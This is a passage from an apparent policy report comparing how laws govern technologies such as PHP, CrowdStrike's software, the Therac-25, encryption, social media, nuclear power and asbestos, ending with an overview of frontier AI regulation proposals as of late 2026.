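A PHP developer noticed signs of the memory flaw in 2024 while repairing a problem that an outside audit had found. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security team drew up several fixes, but one would have broken older programs, another could have made websites easier to knock offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons. The team needed a consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, and nobody yet knew how an attacker could exploit the flaw, so the work stalled for months. In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif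 demonstrated an attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day.

Suppose an attacker had used the flaws to copy an online shop's customer records and shut the shop down for a week.

| Who might sue | Whom | For what | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | PHP's developers | Lost sales and the cost of repairs | The disclaimer in PHP's licence terms |
| The shop's customers | PHP's developers | Fraud and other losses from the stolen data | The economic loss rule, and defendants with little money |
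| The shop's customers | The shop | Failing to protect their data | Proving that the shop was careless |
| The shop | A company that sold it equipment or services containing PHP | Breach of contract | The cap on damages in that contract |

According to Ramsey's *PHP RFC* (2025), PHP's terms match a standard open-source licence apart from a few special clauses. The terms exclude liability for lost data, lost profits and business interruption, even if a contributor was negligent. A shop that uses PHP also paid nothing for it, so it would struggle to argue that anybody had sold it a warranty.

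The shop's customers never agreed to the disclaimer, so it might not bind them, but they would have trouble finding a defendant worth suing. PHP's copyright belongs to many contributors. Its security team operates separately from the Foundation and is made up of volunteers and developers the Foundation pays (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and is funded by donations and grants.

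The customers' best evidence of carelessness would be the Foundation's statement that the delay was "a structural failure". Even so, a court would have to decide whether a careful developer in 2024 would have broken thousands of add-ons to fix a security flaw that nobody knew how to exploit.

The shop's position would depend on when it was attacked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before a fix was available. The Foundation's director told Reuters that it had no evidence of any attack succeeding before the flaws became public. A shop that left its server unpatched for weeks after the fix came out would be much easier to blame, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

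Large companies also had to check whether the flaws affected their products. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat issued advisories. These companies could pay damages, and they have contracts with their customers, although the companies wrote those contracts themselves.

Approval before release would probably not have caught the flaws. They remained for ten years in code anyone could read, and the 2024 audit led only to the first hint of one of them. Making the developers liable would not have helped much either, since they had little money to lose and volunteers might have quit. PHP lacked money from its users. Suppose a flaw would cost each of a million websites $10 and a proper repair would cost $1 million. The repair would save the websites $10 million in total, but no single website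 would pay $1 million to save $10.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, has paying customers and enough money to be worth suing. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update to its security program. The update called for 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. The program then tried to read memory it should not have, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

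Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people. In a lawsuit filed that October, it put its losses at more than $500 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that a CrowdStrike lawyer had already said the company's liability should be less than $10 million because the contract capped it. If the cap holds, Delta will recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

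Courts often refuse to enforce such caps against a company that was grossly negligent, which in Georgia means it failed to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that this was enough for the gross negligence claim to proceed. The judge also let Delta argue that CrowdStrike had trespassed on its computers by forcing the update through an unauthorised back door, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The judge did not decide whether Delta's allegations were true. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

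Stranded passengers who had no contract with CrowdStrike sued it, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that the court held that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services, preempted the claims against the software company. But in January 2026 a judge allowed some of the claims passengers brought against Delta, according to Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*.

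Without waiting for the courts, CrowdStrike promised within weeks to release updates like the one that caused the outage in stages, and to give customers more control over when they received them. Fear of losing customers was probably enough to prompt these changes, but only after the outage had happened.

### Software inside machines

When software controls a dangerous machine, regulators usually review it as part of the machine. The best-known failure of such software involved the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation. It could fire a weak electron beam directly at a patient, or a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical safeguards against firing the strong beam without the target in place, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software to prevent this.

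Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, which killed three of them. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then went back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and did not register changes made in that time. It fired the strong beam with no target in the way, and the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Since minor malfunctions were common, the operator pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second dose. The hospital's physicist and the operator later found they could reproduce the fault by typing quickly.

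The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had insisted after earlier accidents that its machine could not have caused them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found that the previous model contained the same programming error. On that machine, the separate safeguards blew a fuse and prevented an overdose.

The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the American market through its shorter review for devices that resemble existing ones. After the Texas accidents, the maker first wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cursor-up key and cover the contact with tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not explain the danger. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan, which it sent back for revision several times. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received a fatal overdose because of a different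 error. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on those passes the machine skipped a safety check. The FDA then asked hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment until the maker had added independent hardware safeguards.

The FDA also changed how it regulated software in other devices. In 1991 it told reviewers to examine how a maker had developed and tested the software, as well as the finished device. Since 1997 its rules have required makers to control the design process and check that their software meets users' needs. But software that never becomes part of a medical device still needs no review, and in 2016 Congress confirmed this for programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle or handle a hospital's paperwork.

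Aircraft software gets stricter scrutiny. Under an industry standard that the FAA accepts, the maker assigns each program one of five levels, based on the worst thing that could happen if it failed. A program whose failure could destroy the plane must meet 71 objectives, while one whose failure could cause only a minor problem must meet 26. This system works only if the maker judges the consequences correctly, and Boeing misjudged them for the software on the 737 MAX.

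### Encryption

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. A company could sell it freely in the United States but needed a State Department licence to export it, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. The government restricted exports so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages, not to protect the software's users.

In 1994 the State Department let anyone export *Applied Cryptography*, a book that printed the code for several encryption methods, but when the same code was on a disk, it classed the disk as a munition.

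Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protects code as speech. A federal judge agreed the next year, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld the decision 2 to 1. The appeals judges were especially troubled that officials had no firm deadline for deciding on a licence and that courts could not review a refusal. But the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government loosened the rules before that happened, so *Bernstein v. United States* never became a binding precedent.

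The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. American companies were losing foreign sales, and a 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls no longer kept the technology from foreigners. Online shopping also needed better security than the government would readily let companies export. For years it allowed easy export only of products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long at the same speed.

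From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single technical review. Instead of applying for a license, people who published their source code for free only had to tell the government where to find it.

### Lawsuits over social media design

Section 230 used to defeat most lawsuits against social media companies because plaintiffs were complaining about other users' posts, but they now challenge the companies' own designs. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which arose after three young men died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash, and their parents said its speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving, encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap because Snap had designed the filter itself.

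In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms in ways that hooked young users. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). The jury awarded her $6 million. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that a separate trial in New Mexico left Meta owing $375 million.

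In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles refused the companies' request for a new trial. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Kuhl found substantial evidence that the woman "was harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". Meta called the claim an attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. It has appealed the verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta has a serious argument, because an endless feed would hold people's attention only if others had posted something interesting in it.

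Massachusetts's highest court drew the same line between design and content in April, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). The federal courts of appeals have not settled the question in these cases. In August the Ninth Circuit let more than 3,000 federal lawsuits continue, but only because the companies had appealed too early, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Companies in its region must now fight a case to the end before they can appeal over Section 230. Meta can afford to do this, but a small forum might delete users' posts at the first legal threat to avoid the expense.

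If each of those 3,000 lawsuits led to a $6 million award, the companies would owe $18 billion. Many plaintiffs would lose, partly because it is hard to prove that an app caused a particular teenager's depression, but the threat is large enough to change what companies do. That August, during a trial, Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. In October it settled another Los Angeles case before trial, leaving Snap as a defendant, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*.

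These plaintiffs avoid most of the obstacles that protect other software companies. They claim injuries to their health, so the economic loss rule does not bar their claims, and a negligence claim does not require a court to decide that an app is a product. Families who sue over AI chatbots have made similar arguments about design. These arguments do not help a business that loses money because a program crashes.

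### New European rules

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, software explicitly counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or over the internet. The maker is strictly liable for defects and cannot disclaim that liability. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that would have prevented the harm.

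The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can presume that a defect existed or caused the harm if the victim shows that this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The maker can still usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence may become harder to use as AI tools get better at finding flaws.

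Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. Delta therefore could not use it to recover its lost revenue. The directive also exempts free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, which probably covers PHP. But a company that builds PHP into a product and sells it is liable for flaws in PHP as if it had written them, so it has a reason to help pay for PHP's security.

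The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets standards that products must meet before sale. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not medical devices, cars or aircraft, which have their own rules. Under the Act's timetable, makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the other main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

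- When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72 hours.
- It may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit.
- It must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter.
- It must keep a list of the main software components in the product, so that it can find out quickly whether a flaw in something like PHP affects it.

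Most makers will assess their own products and declare that they comply, much as American carmakers do. An outside body has to check some products, such as firewalls. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Non-profit organisations that support free software used in business, which probably include the PHP Foundation, have lighter duties and do not face these fines.

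### Is the light regime worth keeping?

The main argument against requiring approval for software is that makers can repair it cheaply after sale. A carmaker with a faulty steering column has to recall every car to a garage, while a software company can send a correction to all its users within hours. Requiring approval for each version would delay every update, including repairs. Some medical device makers used to tell hospitals that security fixes needed new FDA approval, and the agency had to explain repeatedly that most don't.

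Regulation might also prevent useful programs from appearing. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues reported in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The law concerned privacy rather than safety, and many of the lost apps had few users, but the finding shows that even moderate costs easily deter small developers. Huber's warning about unseen losses applies here, because people don't notice the absence of an app that was never written.

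A cheap software fix protects people only if it is installed and works. Many PHP servers were running old versions when the October fixes came out. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had to patch another seven critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete. An update can also cause harm, as CrowdStrike's did. The FDA traced 242 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software, and in 192 of them the maker had introduced the fault while changing the software after it was first sold.

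A later update cannot undo some kinds of harm, such as the theft of medical records or a radiation overdose. Buyers would pay more for secure software if they could recognise it, but most cannot, so a company that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to one that doesn't. When attackers get in, people who never chose the software bear much of the loss, such as the customers of a shop whose website runs on PHP.

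In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop software companies with market power from disclaiming all liability, while protecting those that followed recognised security practices. Congress did not pass such a law during Biden's presidency. It would have kept most of the advantages of the light regime, because it would not have applied to volunteers and companies could still have released updates without permission. It would not have solved the problem of proving what a particular flaw had cost each victim.

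## Which features went with which kind of law

The table compares the eight technologies, each at the time of the American law that most shaped how it was controlled. Software has no such law, so its row describes the present. "Maker" means whoever a court would have held responsible, which for steamboats and radio was the owner of the boat or station.

| Technology | Could victims trace the harm? | How soon did it appear? | Could the maker pay? | Who was exposed? | A discrete thing to test? | How many makers? | How established? | Disaster first? | Did industry want the law? | Regime |
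|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (1852) | Yes, but not always the fault behind it | At once | Often not | Passengers, crew | Yes, each boiler | Many small owners | 41 years in use | Yes, many | Western owners did | Approval of each boat |
| Drugs (1938, 1962) | Sometimes | Days to years | Usually | Patients | Yes | Many | Old industry, but approval covered new drugs | Yes, both times | No | Notification, then approval |
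| Pesticides (1964) | Crop damage yes, cancer rarely | Days to decades | Usually | Farmers, neighbours, consumers, wildlife | Yes | A few large, many small | Decades in use, already registered | No, but *Silent Spring* | It accepted registration | Approval |
| Industrial chemicals (1976) | Rarely | Often decades | Often | Workers, neighbours | Yes, but 62,000 of them | Many | Very | Scares, no single disaster | No | Notification for new ones, little for old ones |
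| Cars (1966) | The crash yes, the design's part in it less so | At once | Yes | Occupants, pedestrians | Yes | A few large | Nearly 80 million in use | No, but 50,000 deaths a year | Not at first | Self-certification, recalls |
| Aircraft (1926) | Yes | At once | Companies yes, travelling pilots no | Crew, passengers, people below | Yes | Few | A couple of thousand in use | Only a naval one | Yes | Type approval |
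| Broadcasting (1927) | Yes | At once | Large stations yes | Listeners, other stations | No, interference depends on the neighbours | Several hundred stations | About six years old | No | Leading stations did | Licences |
| Software (no general law) | Sometimes | Seconds to years | Companies yes, volunteers no | Users and their customers | Only until the next update | Very many | Everywhere | Yes, but no law followed | Not applicable | Mostly contract terms |

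### Testing the explanations

Shavell's factors fit steamboats well. Owners were often too poor to pay damages, few victims sued, and Congress turned to inspection after 14 years of relying mainly on lawsuits. The harm from industrial chemicals appeared late and was hard to trace, so Shavell's reasoning would predict strict control, but chemicals already on the market faced almost none. Software also lacks the strict control this reasoning would predict, even though few of its victims can sue and the volunteers who write some of it could not pay damages. Broadcasters needed licences even though a station could soon find out who was drowning out its signal.

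Glaeser and Shleifer expected regulation to follow the growth of large firms that can subvert the courts. Cars fit this pattern, but steamboats and aircraft do not, because steamboat owners and aircraft makers were small when Congress required approval. Software does not fit either, despite having some of the largest companies in history. However, Glaeser and Shleifer were explaining regulation between 1887 and 1917, and none of the laws in the table dates from then.

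Shleifer later offered another reason, which is that writing rules and training inspectors costs so much at the start that regulation is worthwhile only once similar disputes become common. He cites a 2005 study he wrote with Casey Mulligan, which found that US states and countries with larger populations have more regulation. This explanation fits the regulation of cars in 1966 but not of aircraft in 1926.

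Huber's rule, that Congress screens new products and sets standards for old ones, roughly fits five of the eight rows: drugs, industrial chemicals, cars, aircraft and broadcasting. It fails for steamboats, for the pesticides already on sale in 1964, and for software, which Congress left alone when it was new. Huber mentions the economist Robert Crandall's rival idea that the older industrial states of the North used strict rules for new risks to hold back the growing South. That might help explain the pollution laws of the 1970s, but it can't explain laws from 1852 or 1926.

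Disasters explain when Congress acted better than they explain which kind of law it chose. The *Moselle* explosion in 1838 and Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 killed similar numbers of people, and Congress passed a law within months of each. The first law relied mainly on lawsuits, while the second required companies to submit evidence before selling new drugs. One likely reason for the difference is that the FDA already existed in 1937, but there was no federal safety agency in 1838.

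Aviation disasters also changed accident investigation and government oversight more than they changed approval. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, connects three reforms to famous crashes. After the football coach Knute Rockne died in a 1931 crash, the Commerce Department began releasing its accident reports. The crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 led to an independent Air Safety Board. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress created the FAA two years later. Type approval existed before all three reforms and remained in place after them.

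Stigler's theory fits the column on what industry wanted. Aircraft makers, leading broadcasters and western steamboat owners asked for regulation and got approval or licences, while carmakers and chemical companies resisted and got weaker regulation. But drug makers did not ask for the 1962 law, and the number of new drugs still fell sharply after it passed. A drop in new products after a law is therefore poor evidence that established firms pushed for it.

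Huber's and Stigler's explanations together cover nearly every approval law in the table. In this combined account, Congress required approval when influential firms had little to lose from it, because they wanted it, it applied to products that did not yet exist, or they were already filing papers with the government. The account fits a little too easily, since anyone who knows the outcomes can keep adding reasons until every case fits. It also leaves out the people who have to push for a law. Early software companies could hardly have stopped an approval requirement, but almost nobody was asking for one.

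### Close pairs

Comparing mostly similar cases is a better test. Cars and aircraft both cause immediate injuries, and engineers can test either before sale. Yet aircraft need type approval, while carmakers certify their own cars and do not always have to test them first. NHTSA's chief lawyer told a consultant that engineering judgment or computer simulations could sometimes be enough (Rice 1990).

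The technologies differed in how many people already used them and in what their makers wanted. Huber was sceptical of explanations based on the greater fear of accidents that kill many people at once, such as air crashes, since old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. The history of aircraft approval supports him, because the first aircraft to get a type certificate had only three seats.

American and European cars were almost the same technology, but the law treated them differently. Timing alone does not explain the difference, since America also had few cars when France began approving them in 1899. In 1902 an American industry magazine called for national standards to reassure nervous buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and EU Motor Vehicle Standards* (2014). But national rules for cars did not fit the prevailing view of Congress's constitutional powers.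 Steamboats had been easier to regulate because federal power over shipping was well established. By the time Congress regulated car design, the industry was huge.

Legal tradition may also matter. Shleifer reports that countries with French-style civil law rely more on regulators, while those with English-style common law rely more on courts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States has a common law system and its government approves each car model's emissions.

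That exception is the best evidence for Shavell's theory in any of these comparisons. The car, the maker and the country are the same, and Congress set up both systems between 1965 and 1970. It required approval for exhaust emissions but let carmakers certify crash safety themselves. People hurt in a crash know which car they were in, but nobody can trace an asthma attack to one exhaust pipe. However, California had been approving pollution-control devices since the early 1960s, so Congress may have copied an existing system.

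A system is hard to change once a country has chosen it. When the consultancy CSES evaluated European type approval, it found no support for switching to American self-certification. Objectors said the switch would create uncertainty, require many more checks after sale, and lead to more lawsuits and high insurance costs.

Ethylene oxide offers the clearest comparison between pesticides and industrial chemicals because it falls under both laws. Toxicity and delayed harm cannot explain the difference between the laws, since the gas is the same under each. The remaining possible explanations are the existing pesticide register and the much larger number of industrial chemicals.

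The FDA regulates both drugs and supplements, and people swallow both. The main difference was that supplements already had users to defend them. Under the 1994 supplement law, if the FDA approves a substance as a drug before anyone has sold it as a supplement, companies normally cannot sell it as a supplement afterwards. The FDA has used this rule against red yeast rice products with more than traces of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug it approved in 1987.

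### Technology and politics

In three of these pairs (pesticides and industrial chemicals, drugs and supplements, American and European cars), the technology is much the same but the law is different, so features of the technology cannot have decided the kind of law by themselves. They did limit the options, since no test of a transmitter could have prevented interference and Congress could hardly have required full testing of every industrial chemical. Within those limits, the outcome depended on when lawmakers acted, who had organised, and whether a suitable agency already existed.

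Some columns mix technology with law. How long a cancer takes to appear depends on biology, but legislators and judges decide how long the patient has to sue. Whether a careless driver can pay depends partly on whether the state requires drivers to buy insurance. The legal system can also change how a technology is regulated even if the technology stays the same, as when NHTSA moved from standards to recalls. Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, reject the idea that pressure from carmakers caused that shift.

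### Nuclear power

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear reactors until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let companies build and run them under licence. Licensing therefore loosened the government's control. The licence requirement fits Huber's theory, because no commercial reactor was yet running in the United States. It also fits Shavell's, because a bad accident could do more damage than a power company could pay for.

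The risk of such damage also put companies off building reactors. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, provided up to $500 million more in government money and capped the industry's liability at the combined total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment.

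The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the current version of the law, which Congress has extended to 2065. Each plant site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That makes $15.5 billion available, or about $16.3 billion with a surcharge. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims would find it easier to win than in an ordinary negligence case. However, they could collect nothing above the cap unless Congress voted for more.

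The Act does more to compensate victims than to deter operators. After a $15.5 billion accident, the company whose reactor failed would owe $158 million, which is about 1% of the damage and the same amount as the owner of any other reactor would owe. It could take more than six years to pay. The company would still have reasons to be careful, because it would lose the reactor and have to clean up. The clean-up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost about $1 billion, while victims received about $71 million in today's money. But because the cap on liability weakened the threat of lawsuits, Congress relied mainly on licensing to keep reactors safe.

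No American nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy. The three-reactor Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims might receive less money, or receive it later, through ordinary lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory also predicts that regulators' approval will come with protection from lawsuits, but because firms fear mistaken verdicts. Power companies wanted protection from having to pay for damage even when the verdict was correct.

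Huber complained that regulators judged nuclear plants without comparing them with the coal plants they would replace. Parson's figures in *Social Control of Technological Risks* support him. Pollution from coal power killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the 1986 accident, and Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By those figures, three Chernobyls a year would have killed about 1,100 fewer people than American coal plants did. The projection is very uncertain, though, and on an earlier estimate of 10,000 deaths, two such accidents a year would have killed more people than coal did. If strict licensing led utilities to burn more coal, it may have caused deaths that nobody attributes to it.

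### Asbestos

Asbestos has nearly every feature that should lead to early regulation under Shavell's theory. Its fibres cause lung scarring and cancer, usually decades after exposure, and an insulation worker might have handled many companies' products. British inspectors had documented the scarring by 1930, and Britain introduced dust rules for asbestos factories the next year. The United States had no general federal limit on workplace asbestos until 1971. In the four decades in between, American workers mostly had to rely on workers' compensation and the courts.

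The courts were badly suited to such cases. Huber writes in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* that under older injury law, a victim had to prove who had caused the illness and typically had to sue within one to three years of being injured, even if nobody could have discovered the injury by then. Someone who breathed in asbestos in 1940 and fell ill in 1965 could be more than twenty years too late. A growing number of states later counted the time from when the victim discovered the illness.

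Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, sued several asbestos manufacturers and died before the case ended. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour. It held the companies strictly liable for failing to warn him, and jointly responsible even though nobody could tell whose fibres had made him ill.

By 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, less than half of which reached the victims. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, had filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its claims later cut payments to 10% of the claims' value.

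The lawsuits discouraged the use of asbestos. American consumption fell by more than 90% between 1973 and 1990, although workplace limits and publicity also contributed. The decline came too late to protect people exposed in the 1940s.

Shavell's theory may explain why Congress should have regulated asbestos early, but Huber's theory and the disaster theory better explain why it did not. Asbestos was already in many buildings and products, and it never killed a large number of people in a single day.

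Courts could adapt further to latent harm. Huber describes, with alarm, a proposal to make companies pay in proportion to the chance that they caused an illness. In the earlier weedkiller example, each of the 280 patients would receive 29% of $1 million, so the maker would pay about $80 million in total, equal to the harm it did. But this works only if somebody knows the percentages and the company is still solvent when people fall ill.

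### Knowledge and control

Parson argues that to control a risk, a society must know what causes the danger and what would reduce it, and must have the legal authority, political support and administrative skill to make changes. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in 1980 that societies rarely have the knowledge and the power at the same time. When a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many of them have an interest in keeping it as it is.

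Asbestos fits Collingridge's dilemma closely, but steamboats don't, because Congress imposed inspection after 41 years and explosions then fell. Parson accepts that the dilemma is real but thinks it is milder when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists can already predict what happens to the pollutants a factory emits, even if its process is unfamiliar.

Nuclear power and airlines avoid the dilemma in a different way. Nobody can foresee every way a reactor or an airliner might fail, but a limited number of skilled organisations run them. These organisations can install backup systems and follow strict routines, and hardly anyone objects to that in principle. Parson calls this "embedded precaution". The operators seem to matter a great deal, since small private planes also need type approval but are far more dangerous than airliners. Precaution can also lapse when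 a maker changes a design, as happened with the 737 MAX.

Risky research can also be fairly easy to control, because governments fund much of it and the researchers know each other. In the 1970s, for example, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments while they worked out safety rules.

Control is harder when scientists discover a new kind of harm from a product already in wide use, as when they learned that DDT builds up in animals. It is also harder when the danger depends mostly on how people behave, as with using a smartphone while driving. Technologies with vague boundaries, such as nanotechnology, may be the hardest to control, because a rule for the whole category will probably cover some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones.

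Parson worked out these groups from cases whose outcomes were already known, and says the groups overlap. The successes are also provisional, since a few decades without a catastrophe may not be enough to show that the risk of a rare one is under control.

### How much eight cases can prove

The table has eight cases and nine features besides the regime. Even if each feature could only be "yes" or "no", they could combine in 512 ways, so many different theories could fit so few cases.

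The cases are also famous, often because of a disaster or a landmark law. This makes disasters look more likely to produce laws than they are, since few people write histories of accidents that didn't lead to one. A different selection of cases could favour a different theory. Including railways, for example, would support Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, which they developed partly with railways in mind.

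The cases are also not independent, because lawmakers copy one another. The 1910 insecticide law resembled the 1906 drug law, and France gave the job of checking cars to the engineers who already inspected boilers. Adding more European countries would help less than it seems, because those that joined a 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicle rules are alike partly as a result of joining. The agreement is based on type approval, which rules out American membership, according to *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, a page by the German carmakers' association VDA.

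### What happened to lawsuits after approval

Approval often came with weaker liability, sometimes at once but usually decades later.

| Product | Approval or licensing began | What happened to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1852 | They continued, and breaking an inspection rule could help prove negligence |
| Vaccines | 1902 | Since 1986, most claims have had to go first to a compensation fund; victims cannot sue over the design |
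| Aircraft | 1926 | Victims can generally sue over an approved design, but since 1994 not over most small planes more than 18 years old |
| Broadcasting | 1927 | Stations had to give up any claim to own a frequency |
| Brand-name drugs | 1962 | The Supreme Court let claims over warnings continue in 2009 |
| Generic drugs | 1962 | The Court blocked most claims over warnings in 2011 |
| Nuclear reactors | 1954 | Congress capped damages in 1957 |
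| Pesticides | 1964 | The Court blocked claims over missing cancer warnings in 2026 |
| High-risk medical devices | 1976 | The Court blocked most claims over approved devices in 2008 |

The right to sue weakened in six of these nine rows, not counting the age limit for small planes. In some cases Congress was trying to keep makers in business. Huber warned in 1985 that lawsuits might drive out the vaccine industry, and the next year Congress created the compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. For devices and pesticides, the courts relied on preemption clauses that Congress had written decades earlier.

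A product may gain similar protection even if no regulator has approved it. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning in *Durnell*, the 2026 pesticide case, to reach nonprescription drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, because their laws contain similar clauses. Most cosmetics need no approval. A cosmetics maker would have a weaker argument than Monsanto did, since no agency has decided which warnings its label needs. But if courts accepted the argument, buyers could not sue over a missing warning, even though no regulator had reviewed the product before sale.

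Congress can give victims back the right to sue. Before the *Durnell* ruling, the House removed language requiring uniform pesticide labels from its farm bill, and the Senate's version left the subject out, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). Neither bill would undo the ruling, because the clause the Court relied on is already law. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who sponsored the House change, said after the ruling that she would introduce a bill to remove pesticide companies' protection from liability.

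## What governments have done about frontier AI so far

As of early December 2026, no American or EU law requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier AI model. Most enacted laws require disclosure instead. But in June 2026, American export controls led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models for nearly three weeks.

| Measure | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
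|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licence | Never became law |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Self-certification and liability | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mostly self-certification | Most duties not yet in force |
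| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Standards and disclosure | In force |
| Trump's executive order (2026) | Voluntary notification | In force |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models (2026) | Licence | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Disclosure and audits | Not law |
| Senate draft (2026) | Duty of care and a power to block release | Not law |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Liability | Not law |

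### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review like the FDA's. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with both and asked for rules on particular uses of AI.

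Critics suspected OpenAI of wanting to keep competitors out, as Stigler's theory would predict. Altman said the rules should spare small companies. That would have protected start-ups at first, but they would have needed a licence once their models caught up with OpenAI's.

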